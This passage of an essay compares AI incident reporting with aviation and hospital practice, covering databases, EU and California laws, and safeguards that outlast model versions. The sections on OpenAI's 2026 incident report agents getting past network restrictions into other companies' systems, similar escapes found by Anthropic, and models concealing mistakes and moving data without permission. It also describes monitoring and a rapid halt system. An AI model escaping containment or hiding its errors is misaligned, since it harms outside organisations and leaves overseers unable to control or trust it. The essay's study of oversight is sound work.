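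The system has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, they can't show how common a mistake is, but they can show how it happened. A report also stays useful for years. For example, an ambiguous phrase in a clearance will mislead next year's pilots too, unless somebody changes it.

### Reviewing AI errors in hospitals

Hospitals have a similar practice, the morbidity and mortality conference, where surgeons review deaths and complications together to learn from them rather than to assign blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for errors and near misses that involve AI. The clinician who notices a problem records the tool, its input and output, what a safe answer would have been and what the staff did. Investigators then add the model version, its settings, the logs and the source of the data, if they can get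 them. A panel decides what triggered the error, how it arose, how it affected care and what to change, and makes a named person responsible for the change.

In an illustrative case from Mui and colleagues, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to renew her methotrexate. Patients with this condition normally take the drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Her pill bottle says "daily", and her old records don't give a frequency. The AI, Claude Opus 4.7, recommends a daily dose. Mui and colleagues suggest a fixed software check on how often a patient takes methotrexate, and review by a pharmacist. Neither remedy depends on why the model made the mistake, so both would still protect patients after the next update.

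Nobody has yet shown that these reviews reduce errors. In the only test so far, two of the paper's four authors separately classified five cases. They agreed on all 20 classifications, but people who helped design a scheme are more likely to agree on how to apply it than people at another hospital. Investigators may also be unable to find out which version of a tool produced an answer, especially when a vendor controls the tool. The hospital then can't tell whether the fault still exists. Mui and colleagues would treat the missing information as a weakness that somebody has to fix.

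A larger difficulty is that people can report only what they notice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* argues that many AI failures look plausible and become part of the routine before anyone recognises them as hazards. Unlike a pilot who nearly hits a mountain, a doctor who overlooks a missing blood thinner does not know that anything went wrong and so cannot report it.

In the earlier example, twenty hospitals together sent out 30 bad summaries a month because of a shared fault. If staff noticed a third of them and reported a fifth of those they noticed, a central office would receive two reports a month. This is another reason to check a regular sample of summaries.

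### Public databases and legal duties

Several other schemes collect reports about AI, but few of them would record that near miss with methotrexate.

| Scheme | Who reports | What it collects | What people have learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, since 2020 | Anyone, mostly from news stories that editors then review | Harm and near-harm from AI in any field | More than a thousand examples, with much recent deepfake fraud, but no failure rates |
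| FDA reports on medical devices | Manufacturers, hospitals and patients | Deaths, injuries and malfunctions | Problems often begin with the data that reach the device |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and of high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | No public collection of lessons comparable to aviation's |
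| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models, and members of the public | Injuries from stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and deception of developers that makes catastrophe more likely | Nothing public yet, as the first yearly summary is due in 2027 |

The most useful lessons for hospitals have come from the FDA's reports. *More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analysed 266 reports about devices that use machine learning and found that about four in five concerned the data going into the device. Mistakes in how people used the devices were much rarer but about four times as likely to cause harm. Both lessons should still apply when a model is replaced, since the new one also needs good data and people who know how to use it.

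The two laws focus on severe harm. The EU generally gives developers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died and two if it disrupts critical infrastructure. The EU's older device rules cover most injuries involving AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so errors in a hospital will rarely qualify. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company plans to comply with both laws, covers its released models and, in some cases, models it uses only internally.

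The aviation industry collected reports of near misses because waiting for accidents took too long and did too much harm. The case for collecting them is stronger for AI, because a new version may replace a model before enough serious accidents have happened to show a pattern.

### OpenAI's 2026 incident

People may also see the first sign of a failure long before they understand it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past network restrictions and reached another company's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, report that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In a hospital that gets a new version every three months, a delay like that would last for most of the time a version is in use.

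The lesson spread quickly once OpenAI had disclosed the incident. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. Its models were different from OpenAI's, but they had also got from a test environment into real organisations' systems.

OpenAI then began to publish other cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that these included models concealing mistakes and moving data without permission. The earliest had happened the previous October, so outsiders learned of it about eleven months later. Under a new procedure, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases will take longer.

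This is much faster than eleven months, but aviation's system worked because NASA has no stake in how an airline looks. OpenAI decides what to publish about itself, and employees who disagree can appeal only to its senior leadership. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework sets explicit standards for disclosure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the incident shows why the whole industry needs stronger safety and security standards.

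### Safeguards that don't depend on the version

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next:

- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring it.
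- When employees start to use the model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's own code. OpenAI then relies more on how the model behaves, on filters that block dangerous requests and on monitoring.
- After public release, the company adds investigations of suspicious use.

Before OpenAI gives employees a new model, it replays records of past coding work to see how the model would behave. Before public release, it reviews the alerts from employees' use. Each stage lets the company learn about a version while relatively few people depend on it. A hospital could do the same by testing a new model on old cases, then using it in one ward, then in the rest.

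OpenAI also built a faster way to stop a model. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a new central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and output also stops if the system itself breaks down.

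Like a trading pause, this works even when nobody knows why the model misbehaved, so it should work equally well on the next version. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the model, and in May nobody yet understood that it needed to be stopped.

OpenAI has gone less far with safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any training run of this kind with a frontier model. The company aspires to make these full safety cases, but says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An argument that was sound for the last model may therefore have a gap when applied to the next.

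### Does turnover destroy the knowledge?

There is good evidence that detailed knowledge of a model's errors goes out of date. In Lopez and colleagues' study of clinicians' notes, GPT-5 repeated far fewer potentially fatal recommendations than GPT-4o. A hospital that had planned its checks around GPT-4o would have had to plan them again. Research is also slow. By the time Qazi and colleagues published their 2026 trial of physicians who received wrong advice from GPT-4o, several newer generations of models were available.

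But even in Lopez and colleagues' study, the kind of error stayed the same while its frequency fell. Other failures have also persisted across versions, such as the decline in performance when details arrive over several turns and the damage from repeated edits. A rule such as "start again with the whole task in one message" can therefore remain useful for many versions, even if a confidence threshold or an estimated error rate can't.

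Corrections can also reach every copy of a model at once, but they may not last, because training the next version can bring an old fault back. In July 2026, OpenAI described turning past incidents into tests for later models, which is one way to keep the knowledge after a model is retired. These tests catch only faults that resemble earlier ones. A fixed check on methotrexate is more durable, because it protects patients from the mistake it checks for, whichever model or doctor makes it.

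Developers and hospitals could settle much of this disagreement by running each new version on the same cases as the previous one. Suppose the old version fails on 40 of 10,000 cases and the new one on 20. If 15 of those 20 are among the old 40, most of what people knew about the old version still applies. If only two are, developers and hospitals should check whether the other 18 are of familiar kinds, such as omissions, or of a kind nobody had listed. A record of how often corrected faults return would show whether fixes last.

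The hospital would also have to measure how quickly its staff adjust. In the example of the update, 1 error per 1,000 got through with the old version and 1.5 with the new one. Suppose staff eventually learn to catch 75% of the new errors as well, so that only 0.5 per 1,000 get through. If learning takes L months and the version lasts T months, the average number that get through is:

(1.5 × L + 0.5 × (T − L)) ÷ T = 0.5 + L ÷ T

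This rate is below the old version's 1 per 1,000 only if staff learn the new version's errors in less than half the time between versions. With a new version every three months, they would have about six weeks. If they needed two months, the hospital would do better to skip some updates, provided the vendor still supported the version it kept.
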